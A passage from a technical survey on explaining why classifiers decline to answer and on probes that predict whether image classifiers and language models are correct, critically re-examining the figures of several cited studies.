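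Across three kinds of classifier and the same four datasets, the counterfactuals changed about one feature on average, but they included only 4% to 50% of the noisy features. The tree's own ranking of features was longer and included 18% to 58%. Part of the shortfall arises because the counterfactuals change so few features. For example, four of the 13 wine features had noise, so a counterfactual that changes one feature can include at most a quarter of them. The rest may come from the approximation, though the classifiers and reject options also differ from those in the earlier experiments.

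The trees' fit shows clearer signs of trouble. On the fibrosis data with a nearest-neighbour classifier, the tree matched the model's decision to decline in only 31% of cases. On the breast cancer data with a random forest, it always matched, but the counterfactuals changed only 0.52 features on average, so many changed nothing. Presumably the model had also declined all the sampled neighbours, so the tree had no boundary to find. Even a tree that is right about the original input can be wrong about the edited one. Running the real model on the edited input would reveal this, but the paper reports no such check.

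Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti's *L2loRe* builds the explanation into the rule that decides when the model declines. Its certainty score is the distance from an input to the nearest counterfactual of another class, and the model declines when that distance is too short. The counterfactual then explains why the model declined, because it shows how small a change would have altered the answer. On data about criminal reoffending, one setting raised accuracy on the answered inputs from 72% to 83%, but the model declined 60% of the 200 test inputs.

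### Changes that would make no difference

A *semifactual* explanation describes a change after which the model would still decline. For the envelope, an example is "even if the digit were upright, the classifier would still decline". Reducing the slant from 0.4 to 0 moves the score from −0.2 to −0.6, which is further from zero but still between the thresholds.

In *Even if*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) require that the model still declines the edited input and that its certainty is at least as high as before. Without the second condition, scribbling over the digit would count as an explanation, since the classifier would still decline it. They also look for a large change, because it would hardly be surprising that the model still declines after a tiny one, and they limit how many features the change involves. To get several explanations for one input, they repeat the search with a penalty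 on features used in earlier explanations.

In Artelt and Hammer's experiments, between 40% and 100% of the semifactuals were valid, depending on the classifier and dataset. Most changed a single feature and included few of the noisy features, which Artelt and Hammer take as a sign that semifactuals identify irrelevant features. This is weak evidence because nine of the 30 breast cancer features had noise, so a semifactual that changed one feature could include at most 11% of the noisy features. The measured share was 9%.

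Artelt and Hammer acknowledge that someone could misuse a semifactual to convince people that nothing they do will change the outcome. A semifactual doesn't show this, because it describes only one alternative input. The model might answer at a slant of 0.2 even though it declines at both 0 and 0.4. This can happen with a neural network, though not with a linear score.

### Feature values that force a rejection

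An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose current values guarantee that the model declines, whatever values the other features take within their ranges. Fernandes and Rocha compute the smallest such set for linear classifiers with two thresholds, $t_-$ and $t_+$.

Suppose we fix the features in a set $E$ at their current values and let every other feature $j$ vary between $l_j$ and $u_j$. With weights $w_j$ and a constant $b$, the highest possible score is

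$$s_{\max}(E)=b+\sum_{j\in E}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin E}\max(w_jl_j,\,w_ju_j).$$

The lowest, $s_{\min}(E)$, is the same with a minimum in place of the maximum. The set forces a rejection if both scores lie between the thresholds. For the digit on the envelope, with thresholds of −1 and 1, the possible sets are:

| Fixed features | Lowest score | Highest score | Forces a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
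| None | −3.0 | 4.0 | No |
| Openness | −1.8 | 1.2 | No |
| Curve | −1.8 | 3.2 | No |
| Slant | −2.6 | 3.4 | No |
| Openness and curve | −0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Openness and slant | −1.4 | 0.6 | No |
| Curve and slant | −1.4 | 2.6 | No |

The smallest explanation therefore consists of openness and curve. Changing slant alone won't make the model answer, so any counterfactual has to change openness, curve or both. The abductive explanation doesn't show how much they have to change or in which direction.

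Listing every set of features is impossible for an image with 784 pixels. When a classifier has answered, only one threshold matters, so one can add features in order of how much each helps until the answer is certain. A declined input must not cross either threshold, and a feature may help much more with one than with the other. Fernandes and Rocha therefore give each feature a variable, equal to 1 if the set includes it and 0 if not, and use an integer programming solver to minimise the sum of these variables subject to both conditions.

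On images of 3s and 8s, this took 0.17 seconds per declined digit, compared with 65 seconds for an earlier method that guarantees only that no feature in the set is superfluous. But the explanations still contained 533 of the 784 pixels on average, compared with 573 for the earlier method, and the model declined only three of the 41 test digits. On a diabetes dataset where the thresholds were only 0.08 apart, every explanation needed all eight features. On heart disease data, the supposedly smallest sets averaged 6.84 features and the earlier method's averaged 6.61, which should be impossible if both methods explained the same inputs under the same conditions.

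The explanations are large partly because the guarantee covers every combination of pixel values, including images that nobody would write. A smaller set of pixels might be enough for realistic digits. Some of the selected pixels lie outside the strokes, which accurately reflects how the linear classifier decides but is hard for a clerk to interpret.

### What an answer would be worth

These methods all explain rules that decline when certainty is low, but some rules decline for other reasons. The system in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) also checks whether a prediction appears to discriminate against a group. It declines such a prediction if the classifier is confident and reverses it otherwise. An edit that only raises certainty could therefore turn an answered input into a declined one. *Auditable Decision Models with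 Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) trains a model with "not enough evidence" as a third class alongside yes and no. A counterfactual for this model again needs a target class, since either yes or no would count as an answer. Language models can also decline in words, which a later section covers.

An answer that passes the threshold can still be wrong. In Fernandes and Rocha's experiments, a banknote classifier was 61% accurate when it had to answer for every input. When it could decline, it was 95% accurate on the inputs it answered, but it declined to answer the other 59%. On the diabetes data, the classifier declined about 1% of inputs and was wrong on a quarter of the rest. These figures are for ordinary inputs, so they may not hold for inputs that a search has edited until they pass the threshold.

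As with CLUE, the class of the edited input doesn't indicate the true label. The nearest counterfactual for the envelope is classified as a 9 only because the original score was already closer to the threshold for 9. If the writer meant a 4, the edit removes evidence for the right answer, and the classifier misreads the digit instead of declining.

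## Counterfactuals that raise the estimated chance of being correct

A classifier can be wrong at any level of certainty, so an edit that makes it certain doesn't show what would make it correct. Joung and colleagues instead train a second network, the prober, to estimate whether the classifier's answer is correct, and then edit the input to raise that estimate. They call a correct answer a *hit* and a wrong one a *miss*, and their edits always target a hit.

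### Training the prober

Joung and colleagues run the trained classifier on labelled images. For each image, they store the last hidden state with a 1 if the predicted class matches the true label and a 0 if it doesn't, which gives them the *hit-miss dataset*. Building this dataset requires labels, but the prober trained on it takes only a hidden state as input.

Training one model to detect another's mistakes is an older idea. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) trained a detector on a classifier's output scores for an image and for transformed copies of it. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) gives its detector only the class probabilities. Joung and colleagues use the hidden state, which contains more information than the probabilities computed from it.

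The prober is kept simple so that its scores mostly reflect information already in the hidden state. It has three fully connected layers, which for handwritten digits reduce the hidden state's 256 numbers to 128, then to 64, then to two scores, one for hit and one for miss.

Good classifiers make few mistakes, which is a problem for the prober. On the digits, the training data contain about 71 hits for every miss, so a prober that always answered "hit" would be right 98.6% of the time. Joung and colleagues take two precautions. *Label smoothing* replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1, which discourages extreme scores. They also count misses twice as heavily as hits. If $p$ is the prober's hit score, between 0 and 1, and $q$ is the smoothed target, the loss for one image is

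$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[\,q\log p+w\,(1-q)\log(1-p)\,\big],\qquad w=2.$$

The published formula adds the same expression for the miss output, which would treat hits and misses alike. The version above gives the weighting that Joung and colleagues describe.

Both precautions change what the hit score means. Suppose the classifier is right about a fraction $r$ of the images that resemble a given one. The score that minimises the loss on those images is then

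$$p=\frac{0.1+0.8\,r}{1.9-0.8\,r}.$$

The hit score is at most 0.82, even if the classifier is always right about such images. It passes 0.5 when $r$ is about 0.71, so a well-trained prober outputs "miss" for any image the classifier has less than a 71% chance of getting right. If the postal classifier is right about 52% of digits like the one on the envelope, the hit score should be about 0.35. The score therefore ranks images by how likely the classifier is to be right, but it isn't the probability of being right.

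### From the hit score to an edited image

To edit an image, Joung and colleagues search the latent space of a normalizing flow, as Dombrowski and colleagues did for ordinary classes. They encode the image as $z=g^{-1}(x)$ and repeat the step

$$z\leftarrow z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\,h_{\text{hit}}\big(f_l(g(z))\big),$$

where $g$ is the flow, $f_l$ the classifier up to its last hidden layer, and $h_{\text{hit}}$ the prober's raw score for a hit. The decoded image $g(z)$ at the end of the search is the counterfactual. They call the regions that changed *obstructive* features, meaning parts of the image that kept the classifier from the right answer. They only edit images that the prober labels as misses, since their interest is in the classifier's weaknesses.

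The formula doesn't include the classifier's final layer, which turns the hidden state into class probabilities, so the search doesn't favour a particular digit or require the classifier's output to change. The final layer computes ten raw scores from the 256 numbers in the hidden state, so at least 246 independent directions in the hidden space have no effect on any class probability. If the prober is sensitive to one of these directions, the search can raise the hit score with an edit that leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

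### How well the prober detects mistakes

An explanation based on the hit score is useful only if the score tracks correctness. Joung and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with ten classes each, using a separate classifier and prober for each dataset.

They report two common measures of how well a score separates mistakes from correct answers. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers have hit scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

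*AUPR* is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an answer raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR equal to the share of wrong answers, so *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) lists that value beside its results. The table adds this value for the prober, calculated from the number of hits per miss that Joung and colleagues report.

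| Images | AUROC | AUPR | AUPR from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.37% | 39.98% | 1.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.39% | 48.29% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 84.17% | 46.66% | 21.1% |
| ImageNette (larger photographs) | 84.24% | 51.44% | 13.3% |

The AUPR for digits is the lowest of the four, but it is about 21 times what guessing would give. For CIFAR-10, the AUPR is only 2.2 times what guessing would give. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPR under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPR is not generally better than AUROC when one class is rare, although Joung and colleagues, like many others, consider it especially useful then.

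Accuracy is a harder test, because a prober that always answers "hit" is right whenever the classifier is. One can calculate that prober's accuracy from either the classifier's test accuracy or the reported number of hits per miss. With 51.3 hits per miss on the digits, for instance, it would be right 51.3 times out of 52.3.

| Images | Prober | Always "hit", from classifier accuracy | Always "hit", from hits per miss |
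|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.60% | 98.50% | 98.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.30% | 92.86% | 92.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.10% | 79.63% | 78.90% |
| ImageNette | 84.59% | 83.92% | 86.74% |

The two calculations should agree but mostly don't, perhaps because the hits per miss come from a smaller group of images that Joung and colleagues set aside to test the prober. If so, the last column gives the fairer comparison. The prober is clearly better than always answering "hit" on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on MNIST. It does worse on Fashion-MNIST by either calculation, and on ImageNette by the second.

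This is partly by design, because counting misses twice makes the prober catch more mistakes but also raise some false alarms. That lowers its accuracy, but may be what a user wants. Another problem on Fashion-MNIST is that misses make up about 2.6% of the prober's training data but 7.1% of its test data, because the classifier fits its own training images much better than new ones. The prober therefore learned from few mistakes, which may not have been typical.

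### A problem with the ranking measures

Joung and colleagues also report FPR95, the share of misclassified images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of correctly classified images pass. It is 3.57% for MNIST, 45.45% for Fashion-MNIST, 69.18% for CIFAR-10 and 59.50% for ImageNette.

These percentages raise doubts about the AUROC and AUPR as well. Each percentage should be a whole number of images divided by the number of mistakes the classifier made. The reported accuracies fit test sets of 2,000 images, or 785 for ImageNette, a fifth of the usual size. With those sizes, the four percentages match 1/28, 70/154, 220/318 and 72/121. But these denominators are the numbers of wrong verdicts by the *prober*, according to its accuracy. The classifier would have made about 38, 143, 422 and 104 mistakes, and only 143 can produce the reported percentage.

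The calculation most likely treated the prober as the model under test. If so, the measures show how well the prober's certainty separates its own right verdicts from its wrong ones, not how well the hit score separates the classifier's hits from its misses. The accuracies could instead belong to the classifier, but the 84.10% reported on CIFAR-10 is far above the classifier's accuracy of 79.63%. The accuracy comparison with always answering "hit" is therefore more dependable evidence.

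### Comparing the prober with confidence

The classifier's own confidence is the obvious alternative to the prober because it requires no extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel established it as the standard baseline, in which an answer is suspect if the classifier's highest probability is low. Joung and colleagues cite this baseline but don't report how well it performs on their classifiers, so we can't tell from their results whether the prober was worth training.

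The paper also compares the prober's verdicts with the classifier's uncertainty. On all four datasets, the classifier had significantly higher confidence and lower entropy on images the prober called hits than on images it called misses. The paper concludes that the prober works by detecting uncertainty in the hidden state. But wrong answers tend to have lower confidence, so any working detector would probably pass this test, and the result doesn't show whether the prober has learned anything beyond what confidence already shows.

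In principle, a model's hidden state could contain information about correctness that its confidence misses. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) points out that confidence is by definition the largest probability the model assigns, so it tends to be high even when the answer is wrong. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) argues geometrically that, because confidence is a single number calculated from the whole hidden state, only one direction of change in that state affects it noticeably at any given point. In Joung and colleagues' digit classifier, that leaves 255 directions in which the hidden state could differ between right and wrong answers without noticeably changing confidence.

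Corbière and colleagues built ConfidNet, the closest predecessor of the prober. Like the prober, it takes the classifier's last hidden layer as input, but its five layers learn to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. For the envelope, the target would be 0.45 if the writer meant a 4 and 0.52 if the writer meant a 9, whereas a hit-miss dataset would record 0 and 1. The graded target shows how bad a mistake was, which helps when mistakes are rare.

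On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, confidence had an AUPR of 45.36%, a network trained on whether each prediction was right or wrong had 47.95%, and ConfidNet had 49.94%. A learned detector can do better than confidence, although the network trained on right and wrong predictions gained only a little over half as much as ConfidNet. On digits, confidence had an AUROC of 98.63% and ConfidNet 98.82%. Joung and colleagues' prober had a lower figure, 98.37%, but it was tested on a different classifier, so the results are not directly comparable even if the prober's figure measures what it should.

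Corbière and colleagues also tried training ConfidNet on images that the classifier had not been trained on, where its mistakes would be more typical. The AUPR on digits fell from 43.94% to 34.22%, but the held-out set was small and contained few mistakes.

Later tests have been less favorable to learned detectors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared ConfidNet and other methods on six datasets, including versions with corrupted images and unfamiliar kinds of object. They measured the error rate among the answers a system accepts, averaged over all thresholds. No method did better than confidence across the whole range of tests. ConfidNet had a slightly lower average error rate than confidence on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (0.53% against 0.56%), but more than twice confidence's rate on photographs of wild animals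 (14.3% against 6.2%).

Their benchmark also shows that rounding can make confidence look like a worse predictor of correctness than it is. Computers often store probabilities with too few digits, so very high ones all become exactly 1 and can't be ranked. For one accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, storing more digits raised the AUROC of confidence from 85.85% to 94.90%. Anyone who compares a prober with confidence needs to rule out this error first.

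Work from 2026 mostly supports the baseline. Shin and Kim compared confidence with 19 other detectors on ImageNet classifiers, under various changes to the images. The best detectors that used only the hidden state scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower in AUROC than confidence. Much of what those detectors measured was how clearly the hidden state belonged to one class, which confidence already reflects. One design choice improved such a detector by 5.6 points when the detector was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence.

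Removing the directions in which the hidden states varied most still left useful information about whether an image was unusual for its predicted class. Adding this information to confidence raised the average AUROC from 85.37% to 85.45% for one classifier and from 83.18% to 84.06% for a weaker one. But the method can't detect a mistake when the image looks typical of the wrong class, such as a 4 whose top is so nearly closed that it looks like an ordinary 9.

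Adding information from the hidden state can even make the estimate of correctness worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier whose confidence had an AUROC of 92.3%. A detector that combined confidence and entropy with the distance between the hidden state and the centre of the predicted class reached only 88.1%. It was fitted on 1,000 images, of which the classifier had got just 76 wrong. This is a single training run of one network, but the prober faces the same shortage of mistakes.

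Hidden states seem to help more with detecting other kinds of mistake than with detecting wrong class names. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) examines a system that finds and names objects in images. Adding internal features made it easier to detect misplaced and duplicate boxes in all 16 conditions tested, but made it easier to detect boxes where only the class name was wrong in just two.

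All this makes it a serious possibility, though not a certainty, that Joung and colleagues' prober is worse than confidence on their own classifiers. One more row in their results would have settled the question.

Another approach uses explanations to detect mistakes. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) compute a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantees the classifier's answer as long as every other pixel changes by no more than a small, fixed amount. They report that the size of this set is a useful indicator of whether the answer is wrong. Computing the set requires neither the true label nor a second network trained on mistakes.

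### The edited digits

Joung and colleagues generated counterfactuals only for MNIST, where their prober did best. They edited test images that the prober had labelled as misses, then ran the classifier again on the edited images. A *true miss* is an image the classifier originally got wrong, and a *false miss* is one it originally got right. These definitions come from the paper's captions, because the main text mistakenly swaps them.

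| Images the prober called misses | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average gain in confidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 90% | 29.21 |
| True misses | 0% | 86.67% | 29.21 |
| False misses | 100% | 100% | 33.40 |

The paper doesn't report the number of images, but the percentages fit as few as 20. In that case, 15 would be true misses, of which the edits corrected 13, and five would be false misses, all of which remained correct. The prober's accuracy supports this count. The classifier made 38 mistakes on 2,000 images. If the prober flagged 15 of those mistakes and five correct answers, it gave 23 + 5 = 28 wrong verdicts, which is an accuracy of exactly 98.60%. It would then have failed to flag 23 of the 38 mistakes, so the method would have produced no explanation for most of them.

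With only 15 true misses, the correction rate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 96%. The gains in confidence also contain an error. The overall gain must lie between the gains for the two groups, yet it equals the gain for the true misses. With 15 true misses and five images in the other group, the overall gain would be about 30.3 points.

Even so, it is surprising that the class of the edited image matched the true label in 18 of 20 cases, since the search had no access to the label. In the uncertainty methods, the edited image's class was a poor guide to the true label. Joung and colleagues suggest that the framework could eventually correct a classifier automatically. On these figures, replacing the classifier's original answer with its answer for the edited image would correct 13 of the 38 mistakes and add none.

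### Why the edits might reach the right digit

If the hit score were only another measure of confidence, the edits should mostly have failed. The entropy calculation for the envelope showed that the quickest way to make the classifier more certain is usually to strengthen the leading class. For a 4 that the classifier reads as a 9, this would mean closing the top completely, which would entrench the mistake by producing a confident 9. The prober would presumably count that as a hit, because the classifier is nearly always right about such clear 9s.

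A prober that has learned where the classifier makes mistakes can avoid this. Suppose digits vary along a line in the hidden space, from clear 9s on the left to clear 4s on the right. The classifier puts its boundary at 0, but the real boundary is at −1, so it misclassifies the 4s between −1 and 0 as 9s. Confidence is lowest at 0, while a good hit score is lowest around −0.5, in the middle of the misclassified digits.

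| Position of the digit | True label | Classifier's answer | Raising confidence leads to | Raising the hit score leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| −0.8 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| −0.3 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In this example, searching for a higher hit score corrects some mistakes, reinforces others and leaves correct answers unchanged. The MNIST results show the same pattern, but with more corrections than the example would suggest. Raising confidence corrects no mistakes, so if the prober caused the corrections, it must have learned more than the classifier's uncertainty. Joung and colleagues' explanation that the prober works by detecting uncertainty therefore doesn't account for their best result.

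The flow could also have caused the corrections. It learned from images of digits, and it makes some changes much more easily than others. If a misread 4 still has most of the features of a 4, the flow may open its top more easily than close it, whatever score the search tries to raise. The corrections would then reflect what the flow had learned about handwriting. They would be useful for correcting answers but would reveal little about the classifier.

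### Experiments that would tell these apart

The simplest control is to run the same search on the same images using the classifier's confidence instead of the hit score. If confidence also corrected about 13 of the 15 true misses, the prober would be unnecessary and the flow would be the likely cause of the corrections. If confidence corrected only a few, the prober must have contributed to the corrections. CLUE's objective, which lowers entropy, would work nearly as well as confidence in this control.

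A second control is an ordinary counterfactual that targets the class with the second-highest probability. When a classifier misclassifies a digit, the right answer is often the second most probable class, so this control could correct many of the true misses without a hit score. But switching to that class whenever the prober reports a miss would also turn all five false misses into mistakes, so at most 15 of the 20 answers would be right, compared with 18 for the hit-score edits. Keeping the most probable class every time would get five right.

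If the count of 20 is right, neither simple rule explains the figures. The search changed the answer in at least 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer was wrong and in none of the five where it was right. If the changes had nothing to do with whether the answer was right, a split this clean would occur about once in 700 times. This is the best evidence for the method, and the test is worth repeating on more images and on the other three datasets.

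Comparing the images themselves would also be informative. If the envelope's hit-score edit looked the same as an ordinary counterfactual with 4 as the target, the prober would have contributed only the choice of target, which the clerk had no good way to make.

A third control is a prober with the same structure but trained on shuffled labels, so that it learns nothing about correctness. Running the search with its score would show how much of the result comes from the flow and the classifier's hidden layers, since any edits that still produced the right digit could not be due to information about which predictions were correct. Several such probers would be needed, because a single one might lead the search to the right digit by chance.

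People should also label the edited images. The reported accuracy is measured by comparing the classifier's answer for the edited image with the true label of the *original*, which assumes that the edit did not turn one digit into another. Suppose the classifier outputs 4 for the edited envelope. If people also see a 4, the edit has made the digit clearer. If they still see a 9, the edit has probably fooled the classifier. Both cases would count as corrections in the table.

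The classifier's higher confidence can't replace this check. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) attacked classifiers with tiny changes to images and tested whether low confidence could identify the altered images. The AUROC was 0.37, worse than guessing, which suggests that the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the untouched ones. A search that raises a hit score could have the same effect, though the flow makes this less likely.

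Kalita and Singh had more success with a stability test. They rotated, blurred and otherwise slightly altered each image and measured how much the classifier's answer and confidence changed. This separated attacked images from untouched ones with an AUROC of 0.83. On ordinary images, the test detected mistakes less well than confidence did in every family of models they tried, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation for one of them. But it needs no labels, so one could use it to screen edited digits before showing them to people.

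A more detailed check would be to run the hit-score search on the misread digits that students corrected by hand for Delaney and colleagues, and see whether it changes the same strokes. Agreement would mean that people also recognise the supposedly obstructive features as misleading. Where the search and the students differed, one could make each edit separately and see which ones change the classifier's answer.

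## Confidence and correctness in language models

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities measure its confidence in an answer much as a classifier's do. The generated text can also include a stated confidence, such as "90% sure", but this may not match the probabilities, and neither shows whether the answer is correct.

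Researchers have looked for a better estimate in the model's hidden states, as Joung and colleagues did for images with their prober. Explaining such an estimate with a counterfactual is harder for text than for images, because a word can't change slightly the way a pixel can. Researchers therefore either change the hidden states directly or change whole words. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, so these experiments use open models, most of them far smaller than the strongest current ones.

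### Predicting success from the question alone

A probe can estimate whether an answer will be right before the model has written any of it. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, gave trivia questions to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and stored the hidden state $h$ at the last token of each question. Then they let the model answer and graded the result. Their probe needs only two averages, $\mu_{\text{true}}$ for the questions the model got right and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ for those it got wrong:

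$$w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the averages. Suppose hidden states had just two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then $w$ is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question with the hidden state (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the side of a right answer. The second number doesn't count, because it has the same average in both groups.

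The probe was trained on trivia and then tested on other subjects. It was compared with the model's stated confidence and with classifiers that saw only a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The probe's AUROC was higher than the best of these by 10 to 22 points on the birth years of notable people, 5 to 18 points on the countries that cities are in, and 28 to 39 points on simple sums. On trivia, one of the question-only classifiers did slightly better than the probe. No method worked on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems.

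Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie in different directions. But the probe did well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic alone can't be the obstacle. Word problems take several steps, and success may depend on steps the model hasn't written yet. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that some models answered "I don't know" without being prompted to, mostly on questions with low probe scores. They take this as a sign that the direction also captures confidence.

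Similar probes work for computer code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a model 444 programming tasks and used the hidden state at the last token of each prompt to predict whether the program would pass its tests. The area under the ROC curve was 0.881. A classifier given only the prompt length reached 0.657, so length could explain part of the result. To control for this, Di Cicco used linear regression to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, then subtracted the predictions. The probe still reached 0.842.

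That rules out a simple effect of prompt length but not an effect of difficulty. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the model solved only 40% of them, so a probe that detected only difficulty would also do well. Di Cicco also limited every program to 1,024 tokens. Some programs may have failed because they were cut off, so the probe could partly be predicting how long a solution the task requires.

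### What the probe is reading

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question can separate correctness from difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. For each question, the model was given a few facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. It answered each question four times, with some randomness so that the answers could differ.

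Kirin's first test used everything the model had written before the line announcing its final answer. In one set of questions, 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been assessing a stated answer instead of predicting whether the model would answer correctly. A later test used only the first 48 tokens and excluded responses that had already reached a conclusion. In that test, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the same tokens.

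Neither number is adjusted for difficulty. For a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin expanded the baseline to include six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof.

| What the predictor used | AUROC over all questions | Right answer ranked above wrong answer to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and facts about the question | 0.681 | 52% |
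| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Over all questions, the hidden states did no better than the baseline. Combining the two raised the AUROC by 0.053, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.006 to 0.109. The last column is better evidence for the probe, because difficulty is the same for both answers in a pair. It is based on only 73 pairs, though, so the 74% could plausibly be as low as 64% or as high as 83%.

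The probe therefore detects something besides difficulty, but this may not be correctness. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion before the right one 78% of the time. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, which is close to guessing. It may be detecting signs that the model is about to answer too soon. These signs are also visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. On GSM8K, the probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly.

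In other studies, much of what probes detect is confidence. Carmichael (2026) found in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probes' signal on average across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to detectors that already used the output. This raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for another, but by less than 0.005 on a second task, where the original detectors were already nearly perfect.

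Features of the prompt can predict whether an answer is correct nearly as well as the model's hidden states can. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on the hidden state was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline built from prompt features, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions. Both differences were within the noise. The paper gives a good reason to expect this. A model's hidden states must contain its decision to refuse a question or make something up, because they produce that decision. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, so the model need not represent it.

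If a model had private information about its own correctness, its hidden states should predict its mistakes better than another model's hidden states do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* and found no such advantage on standard evaluations. They suspect this is because different models tend to get the same questions right, so a probe could succeed by recognising questions that are hard for models in general. This explanation fits the trivia results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, where a summary of the question from an unrelated model predicted correctness slightly better than the model's own hidden states did. It doesn't explain why their probe of the model's hidden states transferred better to other subjects.

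Some mistakes may be undetectable from a model's hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of false answer. One kind has distinctive hidden states and is easy to detect. The other has hidden states that largely overlap with those of factual answers, so standard detectors fail on it, just as they can on a 4 that looks like an ordinary 9.

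### Popular misconceptions

Hidden states are clearly better than output-based measures at predicting correctness on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. A model can be confident in a misconception because it appeared often in the training data, so the model's confidence is a poor guide to correctness. In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), output-based measures had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.64 across four models, while probes of hidden states reached 0.80 to 0.94. The word "confidence" in the title refers to the model's internal representation of correctness, not to its output probability.

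The advantage of using hidden states disappeared on three ordinary question sets. When one model was asked whether an answer was true, the probability it gave to "true" achieved an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as the 0.91 to 0.97 from hidden states.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from the TruthfulQA result about detecting a model's own mistakes. First, Cho and colleagues supplied ready-made right and wrong answers and recorded the hidden state after each, so their probe separates true answers from false ones regardless of who wrote them. Second, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA transferred badly, with average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the three other datasets, apparently because it had learned something specific to misconceptions. Training on several datasets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models.

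*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing answers: a direction in the model's hidden states, learned from 50 questions, and the model's own probabilities. Using the direction raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points on factual questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. But the probability baseline was weak. It scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, and on science questions with four options it chose the right answer only 35% to 48% of the time. Beating it doesn't show that hidden states reveal more about correctness than the best output-based measure would.

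The advantage also disappeared when the model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to choose one. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the answer the model gave without random sampling. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have scored 46.7%. They attribute the result to format, because the direction came from short, ready-made answers, while the model's own answers varied in length and wording. The direction can therefore help choose between prepared answers, but this test gives no evidence that it can identify mistakes in answers a model writes itself.

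### Steering towards correctness

Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Steering tests this by adding a direction to the hidden state while the model is running:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,v .$$

Here $v$ is the direction, often one that a probe has learned, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. The model then continues its computation from $h'$. If the direction matters, the output should change in the expected way, and a negative $\alpha$ should have the opposite effect.

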